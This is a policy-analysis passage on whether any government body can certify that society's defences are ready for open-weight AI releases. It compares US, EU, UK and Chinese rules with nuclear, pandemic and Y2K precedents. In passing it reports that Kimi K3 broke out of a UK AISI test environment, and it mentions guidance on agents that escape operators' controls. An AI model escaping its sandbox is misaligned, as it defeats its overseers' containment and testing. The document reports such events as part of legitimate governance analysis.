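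One likely reason for the exclusion is that open models had not matched the best closed ones. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced a model and said it ranked first on CyberGym. The administration also wants American open models to succeed. According to The Straits Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that week that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

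Including open-weight models would have had a limited effect, because a company can decline a voluntary review and a Chinese developer has little reason to hand its model to the US government a month early. The review reportedly evaluates models for cybersecurity risk. A column in Semafor defends the secrecy, arguing that there is little to hide yet because the science of evaluation is young, and that the real benefit is giving the government a head start on what is coming. That head start could help officials prepare defences, but the public would get no finding on whether they had done so.

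### Why the order on Fable 5 would not work on published weights

In 2026 the US government took two commercial models away from their users through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

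The order took effect quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off, whereas a developer can't shut down copies of published weights that others are running. US export rules also generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. A Chinese company published GLM-5.3's weights from China, so there was no American exporter to license.

Before publication, however, Commerce might tell a US developer that uploading its weights to a public site needs a licence, because foreigners will download them. That would give it the power to stop a release, though a contested one. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. Those protections would favour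 narrow criteria, quick decisions and access to a court. A vague finding that "society is not ready" would be hard to defend in court, while measured patching rates would at least give a judge evidence to examine.

Export officials have no duty to collect such measurements. A licence decision concerns who abroad may receive a technology and what they might do with it, so the state of American hospitals' backups is not obviously relevant. Khawam sees a role for export controls at the right chokepoints. Commerce already acts at one of them, the supply of computing power. On 16 November it issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a rule may lengthen the adaptation buffer by delaying a foreign open-weight model.

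### The EU can order a model off the market, but only after the fact

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach over open weights. Its recitals list direct download as one way to place a general-purpose model on the market, so the Act can cover a foreign developer that publishes weights for European users. Developers who publish under a free and open licence are exempt from some paperwork, unless their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The most heavily trained Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

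Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act defines systemic risk partly by effects on public health, safety and society as a whole, so the term covers more than what a model can do in a laboratory. Developers may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The sources of risk that signatories have to consider include how they release a model, how easily others can strip its safeguards, and the balance between attack and defence.

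A developer that follows the Code therefore has to consider something close to societal readiness, but it does so alone and has no right to see a hospital's patching records or a DNA supplier's screening results. The Commission's AI Office can check the developer's reasoning, demand documents, and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts. However, the Act does not direct the office to inspect the defences on which that reasoning depends.

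The Commission also has powers that the US review lacks. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern, it may request further safeguards. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, 12 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

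The difficulty with open weights is timing, because the Act contains no approval step before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Notice may therefore arrive before publication, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply. After release, the Commission could make the developer take down its own copy, but other people's copies would stay in use. According to noze, within eight days of the GLM-5.3 release, outsiders had posted several compressed versions that run on smaller machines, and one set had 74,544 downloads.

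### The United Kingdom tests models without power over their release

UK AISI is part of a government department, and no statute gives it authority over developers. It tests closed models by agreement with the companies that make them. Once an open-weight model is released, UK AISI can download and test it without an agreement, but attackers can download it too.

The tests of Kimi K3 show the limits of that role. The UK and US institutes tested the model in July, the month Moonshot released it. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. The institute could warn the public about such a result but could not have forbidden the model's publication, and no UK law requires a developer in Beijing or London to get permission before publishing weights.

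The UK has public experts on defences, such as the NCSC, which advises organisations on how to protect themselves. But no law requires the NCSC and UK AISI to combine their evidence into a finding about a particular release.

### China's filing rules concern services, and its new export list may waive open weights through

China has more legal control over AI than the other three, but most of it applies to services for its own public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exclude organisations that develop models without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A developer that runs a chatbot and also publishes weights has to file for the chatbot, but that filing is not a permit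 to release the weights.

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the technical requirements behind the filing. They deal mainly with training data, forbidden or harmful answers, and the handling of user information. TC260's broader AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, also covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. But the framework is guidance, and it includes no test of whether hospitals or power companies could withstand an attack. In early November 2026, China's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson.

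A proposal of 16 October 2026 would reach weights more directly. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only under licence. The large-model entry covers weights, source code, architecture and training methods. As ChinaTalk explains, a model would fall under it by meeting any one of these conditions:

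- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, which no released Chinese model is thought to have reached;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is true of four Chinese models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, specialised abilities, usage or safety.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well below the size limit. A successor that led a cyber benchmark might still meet the top-ten condition, because a narrow ranking could be enough. The draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often differ.

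The ministry also proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and to require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Its spokesperson justified these proposals by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, in answers reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Like the case for certifying readiness, this reasoning starts from what an attacker could do to a country's systems, but it doesn't address how well those systems would withstand an attack.

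The ministry plans to give up most of this power over open weights. Publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said would let exports go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the list. These concessions could even speed up releases, since ChinaTalk points out that developers of very large models have a reason to publish before the rules become final.

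It is less clear how the proposed bans would apply to a general-purpose model that also writes attack code. A banned technology cannot get a licence, automatic or otherwise. But the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), interprets the draft bans as depending partly on whether a system is built for sensitive uses such as attacks on infrastructure, so a general model may fall outside them. The firm also warns that companies cannot rely on the open-source concessions yet, because they are as provisional as the restrictions.

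One part of the announcement is already binding, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list licensing model weights for use abroad as one case that requires registration. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. ChinaTalk notes that it also includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be meant to catch open publication. A public download has no particular recipient or destination, so officials would learn little from the form about whose defences the model might test.

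The draft has apparently changed companies' behaviour anyway. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Tencent had cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson present these moves as a response to the proposed ban, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since it can charge for a model that customers cannot download. Weakening a model's offensive abilities reduces the harm that defences have to handle.

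### What a search to December 2026 found

The search found no public body with a mandate to decide whether society's defences can handle the release of an open-weight model. It covered laws, orders and official proposals in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, together with news and legal commentary, up to 2 December 2026. It did not cover other countries, and the US review framework is secret, so that framework could contain such a mandate.

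| Power | Does it reach open weights? | Does it examine society's defences? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | No, according to officials' reported decision in August | No sign of it; the reported subject is the model's cyber risk | No |
| US export control | Possibly before publication by a US developer | No duty to do so | Yes for a hosted model; untested for open weights |
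| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Partly, through the developer's own risk assessment | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but copies survive |
| UK AISI | Yes, as a tester | No duty to do so | No |
| China's service filing | Only where the developer also runs a public service in China | No | It can block the service in China but not the weights |
| China's draft export list | Yes, above its thresholds | No | For banned technology, if adopted; open-source licences would be automatic |

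Neither China nor the United States had closed the gap by early December. China's consultation ended on 15 November, and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft. Lau and colleagues report that in the United States, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting and audits, and that Democrats had won control of both chambers of the next Congress.

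American proposals on open-weight models differed. In November two Republican committee chairmen called for a ban on Chinese AI models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The ban would restrict American operators but not attackers, and a hospital covered by it might lose a tool like the one that helped Hugging Face analyse an intrusion into its systems. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across industries, according to Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

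In November, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. This is the proposal closest to a government power over release. An official with that authority could keep weights from being published, but would still need some way to tell when defences had improved enough to lift the halt.

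## Has any authority certified a society as ready for a hazard before?

Authorities have made similar findings for other hazards, but always for a limited area, group of institutions or type of event. US nuclear regulators come closest to certifying readiness. Before a new reactor can run, they must find that people living nearby can be protected if it fails. The World Health Organization (WHO) organises reviews of how well countries could handle an epidemic. US bank examiners rated thousands of banks on their readiness for 1 January 2000, when engineers expected many older computers to misread the date.

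### Reactors: a finding that the law requires

Before 1979, US regulators paid little attention to emergencies beyond a nuclear plant's fence because they assumed safety equipment and good management made such emergencies unlikely. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year exposed poor coordination between the utility and local governments. In 1980 Congress made an adequate emergency plan a condition of an operating licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its own rule a few weeks later.

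The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* currently bars the NRC from issuing an initial operating licence unless the agency finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges state and local plans, mainly by reading them, and the NRC judges the operator's plan for the site. FEMA's finding stands in licensing hearings unless someone rebuts it with evidence, but the NRC makes the final decision.

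Plans must meet 16 standards. For instance, someone must be responsible for each task, and staff must be available to respond around the clock. Operators must estimate how long an evacuation would take, and the authorities must have a way to warn the public. Organisers must hold regular exercises and correct any faults they find. The planning zone for airborne radiation generally extends about 10 miles from the plant, and the zone for contaminated food about 50 miles.

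The standards describe arrangements but set no level of protection. NRC (1988), explaining a change to the rule, stated that the rule requires no particular evacuation time or reduction in radiation dose, and that plans have no uniform "passing grade" other than adequacy. NRC staff later proposed tying the finding explicitly to the 16 standards, to clear up ambiguities from ten years of using the rule. A readiness certificate for an AI model would have the same problem if it listed programmes without stating how much harm they must prevent.

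The NRC also both certifies readiness and authorises the activity, two judgments that are better kept apart. NRC's *Director's Findings Regarding Shoreham Emergency Preparedness* (1990) describes the emergency finding as one step towards a wider finding that the plant will not endanger the public. The commission makes both findings and grants the licence. An applicant whose plan misses some of the standards may still get a licence by showing that the gaps are insignificant, that other measures compensate for them, or that there are "other compelling reasons" to let the plant run. A licence granted on that last ground would be little evidence of whether people living near the plant were safe.

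The NRC is less strict about emergency plans than about safety equipment. If it finds a running plant's emergency preparedness inadequate, the operator has four months to correct the problem before the NRC must decide whether to shut down the reactor, whereas a major fault in the emergency cooling system would warrant immediate shutdown. This difference makes sense where emergency plans are a backup to the reactor's own safety systems. Open-weight models have no equally dependable built-in safeguards, so an AI certifier would have reason to be stricter about society's defences than the NRC is about emergency plans.

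Under federal regulations, FEMA charges a nuclear plant's operator a fee when the NRC asks for an interim readiness finding. The conflict of interest is limited because the operator cannot hire a more lenient examiner instead.

### Shoreham: a finding without the county

The hardest test of this system came at Shoreham, a nuclear plant that the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built in Suffolk County, New York. The county had supported the project. According to LILCO (1983), a legal brief that gives one side's account, the county executive urged immediate licensing in 1970, and the county signed a contract in 1981 to prepare an emergency plan. In February 1982 the county repudiated the contract. Its consultants then spent nine months and $600,000 on a separate draft plan.

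In February 1983 the county legislature resolved that no plan could protect residents from a serious accident and that adopting one would mislead them into thinking they were protected. It also ended the county's planning. The county then asked the NRC to stop the licensing case, arguing that no licence was possible without its participation. LILCO replied that this would let any local government close any plant, including those already running, even if the public was safe. LILCO also pointed out in its brief that the county's own consultants never wrote that emergency planning was impossible.

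New York State refused to take part as well. The rule requires a finding that protective measures "will" be taken, and the officials who controlled the police and the roads had declined to plan any. According to a later NRC ruling, LILCO proposed that its own employees and contractors run the response instead, supported by organisations such as the Red Cross and the Coast Guard. LILCO also argued that officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. As evidence, it cited a December 1983 press release in which Governor Mario Cuomo discussed a possible accident at the plant, according to another NRC decision.

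The courts protected LILCO's right to test its plan but did not make the county take part. In 1986 a federal court struck down a county law that made it a crime to play the part of county officials in an emergency exercise without the legislature's approval (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). A year later an appeals court held that federal law did not override the county's refusal to plan (Environmental Law Reporter, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of*, 1987).

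In 1986 the NRC accepted LILCO's argument about officials, which became known as the "realism doctrine". The commission reasoned that in a serious accident, state and county officials would do their best and would use LILCO's plan because it was clearly better than no plan. In late 1987 the NRC wrote the doctrine into its rule. It would judge a utility's plan by the same 16 standards as a government plan, but would make allowances where meeting a standard required government cooperation. It could also presume that officials would generally follow the utility's plan, although opponents could try to rebut that presumption.

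The proposal drew some 11,500 individual letters and 27,000 form letters. The NRC described the rule as general but acknowledged that only two pending applications raised the issue, those for Shoreham and for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Massachusetts, New York and others challenged the rule and lost in the First Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). The court thought it reasonable to expect that, in an accident, governments that had opposed a plant would follow the only plan available. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had objected that the rule also assumed local governments would have the resources to carry out the plan. The court did not read the rule as making that assumption and left the objection unresolved.

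FEMA had been reluctant to judge a plan without government participation, because it would have to guess too much. In January 1988 the NRC asked FEMA to review LILCO's plan under a set of criteria and assumptions, and to decide whether the plan gave reasonable assurance of protecting the public within that framework (FEMA, 1988). LILCO held an exercise that year, and in September FEMA's regional office recommended a positive finding. The exercise had exposed some inadequacies but showed that the staff of LILCO's response organisation were adequately prepared overall. It was good evidence about those staff, but it could not show how well county officials would carry out a plan they had refused to help write.

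The commission dismissed the state, the county and the town of Southampton from the licensing case. In February 1989 LILCO agreed to sell the plant to a state authority that New York law barred from operating it, in return for the state's support for rate increases, according to an NRC order enclosed with a letter from the commission's chairman (Carr, 1990). About six weeks later the commissioners voted 4–0 to license Shoreham at full power. The $5.5 billion plant was the first in the US to get a licence on the basis of a utility's own emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*.

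The reactor had run only intermittently and at low power, between July 1985 and June 1987. According to a later NRC review, its fuel use was equivalent to about two days at full power. No accident ever tested the readiness finding, so nobody knows whether it was right. The county and the state did not accept it, and their opposition closed the plant despite the licence.

A certifier of readiness for an AI release would also depend on people it could not command, such as hospital managers and DNA suppliers. It could reasonably presume that a hospital under attack would do its best. But the hospital can't restore records from backups it never made, so resources, a question the court set aside, would matter a great deal.

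### Pandemic scores: a test within months

Before COVID-19, two main assessments rated how ready countries were for an epidemic. In WHO's voluntary Joint External Evaluations (JEEs), a country invites outside experts to score its capacities under the International Health Regulations, the agreement that governs how countries detect and report outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019. They did not need an invitation from each country, and compiled the index largely from public information on matters such as prevention, detection, response and the health system. Neither assessment had legal effect, and a low score did not oblige a government to act.

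The first comparisons with COVID-19 deaths were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both scores with countries' deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two scores correlated strongly with each other, at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. They correlated only weakly with deaths (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE), and higher scores went with more deaths. Two certifiers who look at similar evidence can therefore agree and both be wrong. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests concluded that the index had failed.

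Some of that failure came from the death counts. Countries with good laboratories record deaths that others miss, and rich countries have more old people, who were more likely to die from the virus. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for under-recording and age, and held pre-pandemic income constant. The table shows how the GHS Index relates to death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means lower death rates in better-scoring countries.

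| Death rate used | Ratio for each 10 per cent on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As countries reported it | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for missing data | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, the death rate was about 10 per cent lower for each 10 per cent increase in the index score, though the uncertainty range includes no effect. The relation was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84. The JEE's detection score had an even stronger relation, with a ratio of 0.73. The corrected results support the scores, but an analyst had to make the corrections after the event, and the results depend on estimates of unreported deaths.

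The result also depended on when deaths were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the major European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 the correlation had reversed to −0.55. A certifier that checked its forecasts after three months might have discarded a useful measure.

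Most of the remaining relation may reflect wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* used excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected in normal years, so it did not rely on countries to identify COVID-19 deaths. Across all the countries in the study, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relation was negligible from 2022 to 2024. Within advanced economies and within emerging economies, the relation was not statistically significant in most years. An index that mostly separates rich countries from poor ones is of little use to a certifier deciding whether a particular rich country is ready.

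JEE scores seem to have tracked deaths from familiar diseases better than deaths from a new one, COVID-19. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* used scores from 96 countries between 2016 and 2019, which averaged 2.70 on a scale of one to five. The scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, but countries with higher scores had lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, note that earlier studies had also linked higher scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases.

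This may be partly because a health service that treats tuberculosis every year gets practice and learns from its mistakes. If the same holds for AI, a measure of readiness that works for ordinary cybercrime could still fail for an attack that only a new model makes possible.

### Banks before the year 2000: ratings with powers behind them

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900, so a bank using them might miscalculate interest or reject payments. Regulators knew exactly when the problem would arrive, which institutions they were responsible for, and what a repaired system had to do.

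The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, told Congress that the federal agencies supervising banks and savings institutions used a common examination programme, trained their examiners together and examined some large institutions jointly. Examiners rated each institution satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. Banks had milestones for testing, contingency planning and customer risk, but examiners also judged the overall project, its resources and the competence of management, according to further FDIC testimony.

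The ratings improved. The Office of Thrift Supervision (1999), which regulated savings institutions known as thrifts, found incomplete plans or other concerns at 15 per cent of them in its first review. About the same share was lagging early in the second round, but by August 1998 the share below satisfactory had fallen to 6 per cent. On 16 September 1999, with 106 days left, five agencies announced that 99.7 per cent of insured institutions had a satisfactory rating (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress*, 1999).

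Regulators could also make a bank act on a poor rating. American Banker's *Testing Lag Causes Slight Drop In Year-2000 Readiness Grades* reports that the FDIC promised formal orders against every bank under its direct supervision that was rated below satisfactory. The Federal Reserve planned to monitor its weaker banks monthly. Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE had comparable enforcement.

The FDIC's inspector general found that examiners rated banks' Year 2000 readiness inconsistently and did not always support their ratings adequately, according to American Banker's *FDIC Inspector Casts Doubt On Banks' Year-2000 Readiness*. One bank got a satisfactory rating although it had no action plan, was behind on testing critical systems, and had received an unsatisfactory rating from its own auditors. A 1998 review for Congress, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, had already found that examiners reported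 too little for the FDIC to track individual banks' progress, and that the FDIC was late in assessing its own systems.

Regulations kept individual ratings secret, so outsiders could not check them. The FDIC explained that confidentiality let examiners and managers discuss problems freely. It also warned that it could not guarantee that all of the more than 10,000 banks and savings associations it insured would be free of problems. The agencies also had reason to reassure the public, because frightened customers might have withdrawn their money and caused the failures that the examinations were meant to prevent.

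Banks had no serious disruption at the New Year, and people still disagree about why. Some credit years of repairs and pressure from examiners. Sceptics say the danger had been exaggerated, and point to countries and firms that did much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the effort reply that many of those countries depended less on computers, or received software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere.

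The ratings can't settle the argument. If the 0.3 per cent of institutions not rated satisfactory in September 1999 were spread evenly, only about 30 of them were among the 10,000 that the FDIC insured. If each of those 30 had a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance that none would have one is 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent, so a quiet New Year would have been more likely than not even if the ratings had correctly identified the riskiest banks. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 4 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, and regulators were pressing those banks to finish their repairs before the new year.

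Any certifier that can enforce its findings would have the same problem, because a warning that leads to repairs will look mistaken if nothing then goes wrong. Readiness ratings could have been useful for directing repairs even if nobody can show that they predicted failures. Testing whether they did would have required comparing smaller faults, such as rejected payments, at banks with different ratings.

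### Why these methods do not transfer directly to open weights

The NRC could draw a zone around the Shoreham nuclear plant and list the governments inside it, and bank examiners had a register of institutions. An open-weight model has no such boundary. Shoreham's licence rested on a presumption about one state and a handful of local governments, whereas even a certificate limited to one country would require similar presumptions about thousands of hospitals, suppliers and town halls, most of which no examiner would visit.

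The year-2000 effort also had a fixed date. Examiners could set milestones by counting back from 1 January, and the ratings lost their purpose soon afterwards. The danger from a published model starts on the day of release and has no known end, because users keep finding new ways to apply it. Nuclear practice is more useful here, since exercises continue while the plant operates. Unlike banks, which could not move their deadline, AI developers can postpone a release until the defences are ready, provided that no rival publishes a similar model first.

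Attackers can also adapt, unlike a radiation leak or a date fault. Criminals would search the country for the least prepared bank, so most of the damage might start in the 0.3 per cent outside a reassuring average. An exercise with a familiar script would therefore overstate readiness. Certifiers would need staged attacks in which the attacking team can change its methods when a defence stops it. They would also have to decide how much to publish, since a detailed account of weak defences could help attackers choose a target, but outsiders could not check a bare percentage.

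Frequent attacks would at least give an AI certifier a record to compare with its forecasts, which the NRC lacked at Shoreham. The certifier could begin counting serious intrusions on the day of release. The pandemic studies suggest treating that count with caution, because countries with better detection may report more intrusions, just as better-prepared countries reported more of their COVID-19 deaths. A certifier would therefore need independent checks for attacks that victims missed or concealed.

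The count would come too late to reverse the release. At Shoreham, LILCO could test the reactor at up to 5 per cent of its power before anyone had approved the off-site emergency plans, and the NRC could have ordered it to stop. A developer can run a comparable trial by offering access to a model through its own servers. Publishing weights is closer to publishing dangerous research, which a US biosecurity board had to consider in the case of bird-flu experiments. The NRC can give an operator four months to fix an emergency plan because it can still shut the reactor down afterwards. A certifier of open weights would have to require the fixes before publication.

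## Could an AI safety institute do it?

A certifier that required repairs before a model's release would need to know what the model can do, and AI safety institutes are the public bodies best equipped to find out. They could write the parts of a readiness certificate that concern the model. But they lack the data for the parts on patching, laboratories and hospitals, and they have no power to demand it. The US institute has also stopped publishing its evaluations, so it would be hard for anyone to check its reasoning.

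### What the UK and US institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its ministers. Besides its testing agreements with developers, it has an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind, according to its website. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't specify the period the money covers.

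The institute has published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber capabilities, and tests of Kimi K3 conducted with the US institute. Of the work it features, a study of how conversational AI persuades people is the closest to societal resilience. That study measured the models' effect on people, which helps in judging the threat of fraud, but it did not measure any bank's or hospital's defences.

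The government is paying other bodies to strengthen those defences. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £100 million for the biosecurity laboratory, £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Another £70 million goes to a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV), which will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

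The US institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most documents use the older name. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A director hired in April lost the job within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the acting director.

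CAISI used to publish evaluations of open-weight models, including several from DeepSeek. In a letter to White House officials on 26 June, US senator Ted Budd cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026). Its results for Kimi K3, which it tested in July, still came out, but by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, Associated Press reported.

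It still helps write guidance. With the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Some of the evidence a certifier would want may now be secret. The June executive order on advanced AI told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capability. Budd notes that the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. However, officials have reportedly left open-weight models out of the review.

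### Which parts of a certificate they could supply

| Entry | Could an institute supply it? | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes, in the fields it tests | Results against alert defenders |
| Harm added by the release | Partly, by running the same tests on models already in circulation | The number of attackers who would use the new model |
| Time until attackers have a substitute | Partly, from the lag between open and closed models | Evidence on theft and on attackers' private work |
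| Patching | No | Scans of operators' systems |
| Laboratory controls | No | Results of disguised orders to DNA suppliers |
| Hospital capacity | No | Staffing, spare beds and tested backups |

The first three entries are substantial, and no other kind of public body has as much practice at them. An institute could also help with the rest. For example, UK AISI could work with the NCSC to run its simulated attacks against a hospital's real security team. It would need the hospital's consent, since no law gives AISI the power to examine hospitals.

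*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, proposes a partnership between AI safety institutes and agencies that know a field. The agencies would tell the institutes which risks to test for, and the institutes would warn the agencies early about new capabilities. This would make the tests more realistic, because an agency could say, for example, which old industrial controllers waterworks still use. But neither partner would be responsible for deciding whether the defences were good enough unless the government gave one of them that job.

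### OpenAI's proposal for a compulsory test

The most detailed plan for strengthening CAISI came from OpenAI, a company that CAISI would evaluate. OpenAI published the plan in June 2026 as part of a blueprint for federal regulation, which Khan (2026) annotated in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what each model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and then recommend changes.

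The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, but it would still decide whether to release the model. The law would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release without penalty.

Khan argues that such an evaluation is closer to advice than to a condition for release, and that when CAISI is busiest, the deadline stops the evaluation from even delaying a release. Khan accepts the value of not letting one official decide what a company may release, and suggests a limited extension instead if the deadline is missed.

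A missed deadline is more serious with open weights, because results that arrive after release can only be used to warn defenders. Publishing results is also less helpful, because attackers could use a finding that an open model is good at break-ins to choose which model to download.

Other parts of the blueprint fit open weights poorly too. CAISI would test a model together with its safeguards, which anyone with the weights can remove. Developers would have to report serious incidents, but they cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Khan calls this a gap in coverage.

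The blueprint treats societal resilience separately, as a job for the whole government. OpenAI wants defensive capabilities to grow faster than offensive ones, but Khan points out that this goal has no metric, so nobody could verify that the government had met it. CAISI could therefore complete all its evaluations on time without anyone learning whether society was ready.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic put forward a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. For open-weight models, only the power to block would help, because a release can't be reversed once people have downloaded the weights.

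A bill that would put CAISI into law deals with open weights more directly. Under Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The definitions would leave out much of the danger, however:

- A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, so no Chinese model released so far is likely to qualify.
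- A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A gang that directed an open model against a hospital would fall outside the definition.

The draft does not make CAISI responsible for society's defences either. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA would provide the grants to help maintainers of critical open-source software with patching. The draft would also be hard to enact. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House.

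### How many models could CAISI test in time?

Under OpenAI's deadline rule, CAISI's budget would determine how many models were released untested. Five capable open-weight models mentioned so far came out between spring and early autumn 2026: DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That is about one a month, and the list is incomplete. Suppose one closed model a month also needs testing, each test occupies a team for 30 days, and the deadline is 30 days, the notice the government's voluntary programme asks for. CAISI would then miss the deadline for any model that arrived while all its teams were busy.

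The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved the same problem for telephone calls that find every line engaged. If releases arrive at random, with enough work on average to occupy *a* teams, and CAISI has *c* teams, the share that goes untested is:

B = (a^c / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

Here *a* is 2. With two teams, B is 2 ÷ (1 + 2 + 2), or 40 per cent. CAISI would have exactly enough staff for the average month but would still miss two models in five, because models sometimes arrive together and at other times a team sits idle.

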